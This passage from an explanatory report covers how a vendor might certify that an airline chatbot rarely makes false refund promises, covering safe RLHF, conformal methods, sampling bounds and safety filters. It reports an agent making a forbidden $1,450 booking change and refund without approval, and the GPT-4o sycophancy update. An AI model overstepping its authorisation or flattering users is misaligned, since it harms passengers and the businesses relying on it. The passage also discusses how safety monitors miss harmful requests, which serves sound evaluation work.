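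The scores are also learned. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for training its cost model on comparisons, because the model has to give one of two replies a higher cost even when both are harmless. It shows two replies labelled safe that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. Two examples don't establish an error rate. The opposite mistake, scoring an unsafe reply as safe, would be worse for the airline. If the cost model gave a low cost to a sympathetic false promise, HC-RLHF would certify the assistant that makes it, at the same confidence level.

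A vendor could fix both problems by replacing the learned cost with a checked label that is 1 if the reply states a refund right that doesn't exist and 0 otherwise. The average cost would then be the failure rate, and with τ set to 0.00001 the procedure would support the exact promise in the airline's draft contract. But the vendor would also have to replace the t-test. If a safety set of 100 replies contains no failures, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is zero too, even though 100 replies are far too few to establish a failure rate as low as 10 in a million. An exact test would need hundreds of thousands of checked replies.

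The guarantee would still depend on passengers sending the same mix of prompts as the safety set contains. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix can change as language shifts or as people rephrase requests to avoid detection. For an airline, a storm that grounds 200 flights would be enough to change it.

### Training against the worst replies

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem of averages a year later. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on average cost is inadequate where rare, severe harms matter. Its method, RAD, compares the whole range of costs. It ranks the tuned model's and the reference model's replies separately, from least to most costly, and trains the tuned model to have lower costs than the reference model at matching ranks. The developer can give the most costly replies extra weight.

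On a 3-billion-parameter model, RAD's results depended heavily on how it weighted replies. The cost model rated 97% of replies safe when RAD put all the weight on the worst ones, but 92% when it weighted them equally. Safe RLHF, the method RAD was meant to improve on, scored 93%, and the reference model scored 55%.

RAD also has no held-out test, so it provides no confidence level. Its constraint adds up the ranks at which the tuned model improves and ignores those at which it gets worse, so big gains on ordinary replies could in principle hide a decline in the worst ones. The paper's proof that a chosen measure of risk will fall by a set amount holds only if the worst replies don't get worse. A vendor could add a held-out test of the worst replies, but that would be a new method that needs its own proof.

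### Searching for a safe reply

A developer can leave the model as it is and control which of its possible replies reaches the user. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for this approach in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, limits the total safety penalty each reply can accumulate. As the model writes, the software tracks how much of the limit is left and treats any continuation that uses it up as infinitely bad.

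The team proves that if there is an optimal way of choosing tokens with a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This is because any strategy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget would have an infinite expected cost, since the penalty for exceeding it is infinite. The result is consistent with the earlier point that a language model gives every token some probability, because a search can discard tokens that the model would occasionally pick.

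The theorem requires costs that are never negative, so that a reply that has exceeded its budget cannot come back within it. It also takes the cost function as given and assumes that the software has found the optimal strategy. The working system approximates that strategy by replacing infinity with a large number, using a small trained network to predict whether an unfinished reply will stay within budget, and exploring only a limited number of continuations. The theorem doesn't specify how many it would need to explore.

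On a safety dataset with 3,400 test samples, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. The first figure is well below "almost surely", and both depend on how a learned cost model scores safety. Ji and colleagues also don't address deliberate attempts to trick the model, which they leave to future work.

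InferenceGuard has no rule for withholding an answer, and its main drawback is the computing time it needs. A deployer could add such a rule and block every finished reply that the cost model scores as over budget. For Alpaca-7B, about 9% of prompts would then get no answer. The deployer could guarantee exactly that no passenger would see a reply scored as over budget, but the guarantee would cover only the score. Passengers could still see false replies that the cost model scores as within budget.

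The more recent *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It uses a small calibration set to decide how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness when choosing replies, and it describes its token-by-token version as a heuristic without an exact guarantee. Its best results came from generating several complete replies and picking the one with the best combined score.

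### Withholding what might be false

Conformal methods use a set of checked examples to choose a cut-off for withholding output, so that the rest is right often enough. They work with any model, including one that the deployer rents and can't inspect.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to individual claims. A language model splits each reply into separate claims, a scoring method rates how reliable each one looks, and the system deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes n questions with checked answers and finds the lowest threshold for each question at which every remaining claim is true. The developer then sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 questions and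 an α of 10%, that is the 90th.

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 99, which statisticians call exchangeability. Its own threshold is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order, so it falls at or below the 90th with probability 90%. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On short biographies, the share of replies without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the method removed about half the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims.

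The 1 − α probability of a correct reply is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. In repeated tests, each calibrated on a random half of the data (25 questions), the share of correct replies varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A vendor that calibrated once on 25 questions and promised 80% could easily deliver 71%. The method also requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions, so a limit of 10 errors in a million would require at least 99,999 checked questions.

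*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the idea from "right or wrong" to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold tightens, such as the share of relevant items a system misses. The developer adds one imaginary worst-case example to the calibration set and picks the loosest threshold at which the average loss is at most α. The expected loss on the next example is then also at most α. *CORA* (2026) uses this method to limit the share of a phone-operating agent's executed actions that are harmful.

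Deleting a claim can make refund advice misleading. Suppose the assistant writes that passengers can cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, then adds that this excludes tickets bought in the week before departure. If the second claim scores low and is deleted, the passenger reads a promise the airline never made. The calibration labels would have to mark the first claim as false whenever it appears without the second. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples replies subject to a calibrated threshold and allows the model to abstain, which might reduce this problem.

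An empty reply also counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filtering on systems that give the model reference documents to work from, as an airline would with its refund policy. At high levels of required accuracy, many replies were empty or useless. The guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration set, or when the team added distracting material. Small models that check whether a document supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation, which is encouraging for a business on a budget.

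### How many answers the airline would lose

For systems that withhold whole answers, there is a simple lower limit on how many they must withhold. Let μ be the share of all answers that are wrong, and α the share of delivered answers that may be wrong. Even if every withheld answer was a wrong one, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this as a first check on whether a guarantee is feasible. A 72-billion-parameter model that made errors at a rate of 24% when picking out names in text would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to get down to 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model with a rate of 42% would have to withhold 35.6%.

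The limit is much less restrictive for the airline. If tuning has already cut false promises to 137 in a million conversations and the contract allows 10, the formula gives about 127 withheld answers a month, few enough to pass to a human agent. But this assumes that the score picks out only the false replies. If catching 127 of the 137 required withholding the most doubtful 5% of all replies, 50,000 passengers a month would get no automatic answer. If the score carried no information about which replies are false, the only valid rule would be to withhold every reply.

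Kotte tested 716 combinations of open models, datasets and scores. Under strict error limits, the best of three statistical bounds could certify only 80 of them. Many of the others failed because the models made too many errors, and newer models would do better. The results on changing inputs are harder to dismiss. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, with error rates above the target, the system exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 cases.

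The guarantee also depends on who grades the calibration answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) shows that, for database queries, a conformal rule's reported risk changes with the labels used to grade it. An airline and its vendor would have to agree on the graders before settling on the risk figure.

### Limiting how far tuning can go

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to tuning. The method starts with a model whose failure rate is already acceptable, such as last year's assistant, and a newly tuned one whose failure rate is unknown. The software caps how many times more likely the new model may be than the old one to give any particular reply. With a cap of 3, a false promise that the old assistant made 5 times in a million could have a probability of at most 15 in a million, before the software rescales the probabilities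 to add up to 1. To apply the cap, the software draws a reply from one of the models and sometimes rejects it and draws again, which requires extra computation but avoids withholding a reply.

The software sets the cap using checked conversations from the old assistant, which it reweights to estimate how often the new model would fail under each possible cap. It starts with the strictest cap and loosens it, stopping before the estimate, plus an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds α. This guarantees that the expected loss is at most α plus a small term, which grows if replacing a single checked conversation would move the cap a lot. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, and only if the mix of prompts stays stable. The exact weights require too much computation, so the working version estimates them.

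Prinster and colleagues tried the method with DPO on a 14-million-parameter model that proposed sequences in a synthetic test modelled on molecule design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules of the task. Setting a cap let the team control that share directly, and moderate caps improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts. This experiment is not a sufficient basis for a refund policy, but the idea suits a vendor that updates its model every few months and wants each version to stay within the same limit.

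It also needs the probabilities that both models assign to a reply, which an airline renting a model may not be able to get. The old assistant must already meet the limit, so if the limit is 10 false promises in a million conversations, someone first has to establish that last year's model made no more than that.

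## Testing whether a failure rate is low enough to promise

The airline's draft clause allows at most 10 false refund statements per 1,000,000 conversations. A vendor that wants to sign it can run the assistant on a sample of conversations, check every reply against the refund policy and count the failures. This works however the vendor trained the model and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it takes a great many conversations, and the result holds only for conversations like those in the sample.

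### How many conversations a promise takes

Let p be the assistant's true failure rate, and suppose the vendor tests n conversations picked at random from the kind the assistant will meet in use. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n,i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to i = k

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. The higher the true rate, the smaller this chance. The exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, so few failures would turn up less than 5% of the time, so the vendor can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the bound.

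If the test finds no failures at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Its solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is just under 3. This is the "rule of three". About 30,000 conversations without a failure support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", and the airline's limit of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000. Every failure found makes the test longer:

| Failures found | Conversations needed for "below 1 in 10,000" | Conversations needed for "below 1 in 100,000" |
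|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 47,500 | 475,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630,000 |
| 4 | 92,000 | 916,000 |

The vendor has to choose n before it starts testing. If it watches the count and stops whenever the figures look good enough, a bad assistant will pass more than 5% of the time.

As with HC-RLHF, the 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. The chance that an assistant is good enough once it has passed also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so that chance may not be 95%.

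The bound also assumes independent conversations, so a vendor can't save money by running 3,000 prompts 100 times each instead of 300,000 different prompts once. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the false promise, which makes the true rate 100 per million, ten times the limit. A set of 3,000 different prompts has a 74% chance of containing no such prompt, and repeating the set doesn't change that chance.

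A better way to reduce the amount of testing is to test only the risky conversations. If one conversation in 20 concerns refunds, and the assistant never mentions refunds in the others, then a limit of 1 in 100,000 overall is the same as 1 in 5,000 among refund conversations. Testing that limit takes only 15,000 refund conversations. The reduction depends on both assumptions, and the airline would want to check the second, since the assistant could also offer a nonexistent refund to a passenger asking about a lost bag.

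### Good assistants usually fail

Suppose tuning and other safeguards have cut the assistant's failures from 137 per million to 6.9, well below the promised limit. In a test of 300,000 conversations, it would still make 2.07 false statements on average, and the chance that it makes none is e^(−2.07), or about 13%. The vendor would most likely not get the evidence it needs, even though the assistant meets the promised standard.

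Larger tests improve this assistant's chance of passing, but slowly. A test of 1,000,000 conversations can allow four failures, and the assistant would pass about 18% of the time. A test of 10,000,000 conversations, ten months of the airline's traffic, can allow 83 failures, and the assistant would pass about 96% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the 300,000-conversation test, an assistant would need a true failure rate of about 0.35 per million, nearly 30 times lower than the promised rate.

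The easiest remedy is to promise a higher failure rate. If the contract allowed 30 false statements per million conversations, a test of 300,000 conversations could allow up to three failures, and the same assistant would pass about 84% of the time. A vendor that understands this will therefore offer a rate well above the one it expects to achieve. Much of that gap is the margin needed to prove the rate by testing, so the airline shouldn't take it as a sign of a bad assistant.

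### Checking the replies

People would need 10,000 hours to check 300,000 conversations at two minutes each, so most vendors would use another language model as a grader.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of the correct replies. It will raise about 3,000 false alarms in a test that contains about two real failures. If the vendor counts every flag as a failure, it will measure a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 per million. It can't just subtract the 3,000 false alarms it expected, because that number varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about 55, which is too large to detect two real failures. Someone has to read the flagged replies, which takes about 100 hours and is feasible.

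Missed failures are more worrying, since nobody rereads the replies that the grader passes. If the grader catches only 80% of false promises, finding none in 300,000 conversations supports a limit of 12.5 per million instead of 10, and the vendor would need 375,000 conversations to support a limit of 10. To measure the grader's catch rate, the vendor could plant false promises in the test and count how many it finds. If it found all 29 of 29 planted promises, the vendor could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures like those. But real failures may be subtler, and a grader built on the same model as the assistant may misread the fare rules in the same way.

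Even established benchmarks contain grading errors. τ-bench, a widely used test for customer-service agents, has a language model play the customer while the agent looks up records, changes bookings and issues refunds under a written policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. The models' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26. A benchmark with errors like these may still rank models sensibly, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 100.

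### The limit of testing alone

In 1993, two papers about safety-critical software argued that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered targets like aviation's, about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on 1,000 machines. They also rejected two ways around the problem: extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs, and running several separately written programs side by side, which helps less than it seems to because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

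Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Start with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating every value as equally likely, and watch it succeed n times in a row. The chance that it also succeeds on the next m occasions is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this is about one half. After 300,000 conversations without a failure, the airline could give its assistant only about a 23% chance of getting through the next month's 1,000,000 without one. Someone with good prior reasons to expect a very low failure rate would calculate a higher chance, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons and very little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such reasons, including the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, and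 thought none strong enough for the most demanding targets.

Ten failures per million conversations isn't an extreme target by these standards. The test needs 300,000 conversations, which the airline's passengers generate in nine days, and a vendor can run many copies of a model at once. The cost of checking replies and the difficulty of finding realistic prompts limit the test. To test for a rate of one in a billion, the airline would need 3 billion conversations, or 250 years of traffic, and no number of conversations could show that the model never fails.

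### How consistent current models are

Published benchmarks are far too small to test the airline's clause, but they show how much a model's success on a single try can overstate its reliability. Researchers commonly report pass@1, the share of tasks a model completes on one try. To measure reliability, the τ-bench family uses pass^k, the share it completes on all k tries.

*GRADUS* (2026) gives both figures for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom support. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, ThinkingBox-Bench, with 507 business tasks such as hotel bookings and insurance claims. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Software checks the records the agent leaves behind, so an agent can't pass by claiming a change it didn't make.

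| Model | Test | Completes a task on one try | Completes it on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | τ²-bench | 90% | 82% (3 tries) |
| GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench | 86% | 76% (3 tries) |
| Claude Opus 5 | ThinkingBox-Bench | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| Kimi-K3 | ThinkingBox-Bench | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 tries) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ThinkingBox-Bench | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 tries) |

The drops would be much steeper if every task were equally hard. A model with a 66.5% chance of success on each try at every task would complete only 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row. Claude Opus 5 did so on almost half of them, so its failures must be concentrated in the rest. A vendor can therefore find the kinds of request that cause trouble and send them to human staff. This concentration is another reason to test many different prompts instead of repeating a few.

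An agent can fail a task by doing too little, without doing anything forbidden, but some of the failures are the kind the airline fears. In a follow-up post from Microsoft, *ThinkingBox* (2026), a simulated traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which the policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of further training on other tasks, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. This is a big improvement, but by the exact bound, 20 attempts without a violation show only that the model now breaks this rule less than about 14% of the time.

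Tasks get harder when the agent has to find the policy first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 700 linked documents from a fictional bank, and in March 2026 leading models completed only about 25.5% of the tasks on one try. An airline whose fare rules are scattered across old web pages may resemble this test more than τ²-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. Besides success, they measured twelve metrics covering four things: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each, and injected faults into the agents' tools.

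To measure consistency of outcomes, they take each task's success rate p̂ and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five tries. Every model scored low, even though the team turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Always choosing the most likely token doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable, because rounding errors in its arithmetic can vary with how busy the server is.

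Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models worked well despite broken tools but could still fail when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often. Still, running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent and none broke a rule, that would only put the violation rate below about 2.3%.

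A more recent Google benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photo, in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The top score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One of the smaller, faster models scored only 18.6%, which matters to an airline considering a cheaper model.

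Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five existing models had failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved looking at images, which a text assistant may never do. The steep fall in the success rate from one try to every try is more relevant. A vendor that demonstrates the assistant once on each refund question shows the airline only the higher, one-try rate.

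### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without collecting hundreds of thousands of conversations. Most use the fact that a model has a probability of failing on each prompt, even when the reply it gives is fine.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing a single reply to each request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always output the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

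Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make a version that misbehaves much more often, collect its replies, and then weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply yᵢ. Suppose the airline's assistant makes a false promise once in 10,000 replies to some prompt, and the altered version once in 10. In 500 replies, the original would probably make no false promises and the altered version would make about 50. Each of those 50 counts on average as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the original's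 true rate. In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The weights correct for how often the altered model fails, but the method works only if that model fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model makes only blunt false promises while the original's mistakes are subtle, the estimate will usually be too low. The tester also needs access to the model's internals.

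The estimates above each cover a single prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk from untested prompts. They measure each test prompt's failure probability p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should often fall along a straight line as the score rises through the highest values. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

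For the airline, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false promise, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm of p has then shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast runs as follows:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest one |
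|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. Based on the forecast, the vendor can expect that in a month's traffic a passenger will type a prompt that the model answers with a false promise about one time in 15.

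Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were far larger. Averaged on a logarithmic scale across all settings, the error was a factor of about 50. They also forecast the chance that at least one reply at scale would contain a specific harmful text, which is closer to what the airline wants to know. The average error there was a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test prompts.

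With an error that large, a forecast of 10 failures per million could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 200. The method also gives no confidence level, and one unusual prompt among the top ten can tilt the line. It is still worth using before a vendor signs anything, because it identifies prompts worth fixing and gives some idea of whether a full test is worth paying for. It can't replace the full test as support for a contractual rate.

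### When the measured rate expires

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and the binomial bound depends on the same assumption. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, make this assumption part of the reliability claim itself. They say a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which applies only to the exact configuration tested. Any change to the prompt, model, policy documents or tools means retesting the affected parts.

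A vendor can go far over the limit without changing anything, because the mix of conversations can change overnight. If a storm raises the share of conversations about refunds from 5% to 40%, and the assistant handles each one as accurately as before, the failure rate rises eightfold, from 6.9 per million to about 55.

Failure rates can also change when passengers raise the same topics in a different way. *XYEval* (2026) reran τ²-bench with simulated customers who make misleading suggestions. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 90% to 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 86% to 64%. The effect on telecom tasks was much smaller, and Claude Opus 4.8 even did slightly better on them, so an airline can't estimate the effect from results in another industry. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several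 orders of magnitude. If a vendor tests only with polite, well-informed customers, the rate it measures won't hold for confused or insistent passengers.

The model itself can also change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The update, released on 25 April 2025, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update looked fine in standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. A few expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

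A more agreeable model is a serious problem for an airline, because it may agree with passengers who insist on refund rights they don't have. OpenAI didn't measure refund advice, so nobody knows whether such errors became more common. But a failure rate measured on the earlier version would not have been a reliable guide to the new version's rate. The change came from preference fine-tuning, which was supposed to keep the model's behaviour in line.

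Repeating the full test after every update would mean checking another 300,000 conversations, but large changes can be detected with far fewer. If a faulty update caused a false refund statement in 1% of conversations, a reviewer who spent ten hours reading 300 random conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such statement. A rise from 6.9 to 13.8 failures per million could go unnoticed for months. In a monthly sample of 300,000 conversations, the expected number of failures would rise from about two to about four, and an unchanged assistant would produce four or more in about 16% of months.

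## Filters that screen what goes in and comes out

A filter is a classifier, usually a second and smaller model, that reads what passengers type or what the assistant writes and blocks anything it scores as forbidden. Vendors often sell filters as guardrails. A filter stops some failures from reaching passengers, though the assistant still fails as often. If it caught 95% of the airline's 137 false refund promises a month, about 7 would get through, which is within the draft contract's limit of 10.

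### From text to verdict

An input filter checks the passenger's message before the assistant answers, and an output filter checks the reply. Input filters help against people trying to trick the assistant but do little when an honest question gets a false answer, so the airline mainly needs an output filter. That filter should also be given the question, because "Yes, you can" may or may not be a refund promise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with one that checks each reply in the context of the conversation. Hired testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, though the new filter cost 50% more to run.

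The filter turns the text into a score. In a filter built from a language model, the score is often the probability that the model would write "unsafe" as its next word. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold the deployer chose, and acts if the score is higher.

The simplest way to handle a flagged reply is to block it and show a standard message. Another is to send it back for rewriting with an explanation of what was wrong. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DynaGuard*, and a small model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Its accuracy didn't improve when the feedback came from three other filters. The third option is to escalate the reply to a stronger filter or a member of staff.

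Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still writing it, which complicates all three. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*, the output filter updates its score after every token and cuts the reply off once the score crosses a threshold. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply, and one tester's attack appeared to succeed because of it. "You are entitled to a full refund" takes fewer than ten tokens, so the airline would do better to hold each reply until the filter has checked all of it, even though customers would wait slightly longer.

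### Seven failures and 5,000 blocked replies

Suppose the filter catches 95% of false promises and wrongly blocks 0.5% of good replies. Of the 137 false promises in a million conversations, it stops 130 and misses 7. It also blocks about 5,000 of the other 999,863 replies. Because false promises are so rare, only about one in 39 blocked replies contains one.

The airline can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. The table assumes that the scores of good replies and of false promises each follow a bell curve, with the two curves spaced to match the figures above.

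| False promises caught | False promises that reach passengers | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 | 360 |
| 90% | 14 | 1,650 |
| 95% | 7 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 29,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 129,000 |

Going from 95% to 99% prevents about five more false promises a month but also blocks another 24,000 good replies. Only a filter that separates the two curves more would improve both columns at once.

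Five thousand wrongly blocked replies is 0.5% of all conversations, but a filter that looks for refund promises will mostly make its errors on correct statements about refunds. If one conversation in 20 concerns refunds and all the errors occur in those conversations, the filter will block one correct refund answer in ten. Escalating flagged replies to staff is therefore much better than blocking them. At two minutes each, staff could check all 5,130 flagged replies in about 171 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, compared with 33,000 hours to read every reply.

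The airline can't tell from a dashboard which row of the table applies to it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter built for production use, warns that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an estimate of either error rate. To estimate those rates, somebody has to label examples independently.

Planted false promises can be used to measure a filter's catch rate, as well as a grader's. If the filter misses 50 of 1,000, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 6.3%, so fewer than 9 of the 137 would get through.

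### What makers report and what others find

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for filters in commercial use. Its Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the original filters with the newer version.

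| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% with no filter | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two results on attacks come from different tests, so they don't show how much the catch rate improved. The fall in refusals may also be smaller than it looks. When Cunningham and colleagues set up the older design again for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, not 0.38%.

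Most of the saving comes from screening in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate model, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe can be set to flag traffic readily because a false alarm leads only to a second check. *Exstill* (2026) describes similar arrangements at other large developers and points out their drawback: the stronger filter never checks what the first one misses.

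A refund filter with the 2026 version's refusal rate would wrongly block only about 500 replies a month. But refunds would be harder to screen than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons rarely come up in ordinary conversation, so a filter can do much of its screening by recognising the subject. Passengers ask about refunds all the time, so a refund filter has to distinguish true statements about them from false ones.

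Filters that anyone can download do worse on the available tests. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own filter with 14 others. These are some of the results on assistants' replies in Russian:

| Filter | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 3% | 16% | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Under 1% | 26% | 153 ms |
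| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Under 1% | 48% | 55 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5% | 69% | 86 ms |

The delays are too short for a passenger to notice. The miss rates are rough because only about 60 of the 945 replies were harmful, and because Oblakov and colleagues used this test set while developing their own filter. They also fed the replies to every filter as if a user had written them, which may have hurt some filters' performance more than others'.

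The ranking can change with the task. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Llama Guard 4 beat Qwen3Guard. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless cases, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful ones on one task and 49% on another, where Qwen3Guard caught 24%. At the airline, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging 100,000 conversations a month.

An independent test suggests that a high catch rate can mislead. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, pointed out that a filter is useful only when the model behind it would have done the wrong thing. Karne set seven filters to flag 1% of ordinary messages and compared their performance on harmful requests that the model refused and on those it answered. Every filter did better on the refused requests, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 when the wording was mildest. Of the mildly worded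 requests that the model answered, four commonly used filters caught between 4% and 55%. The model's refusals and the filters' flags both depended partly on how bluntly a request was phrased, so the model and the filters missed the same ones.

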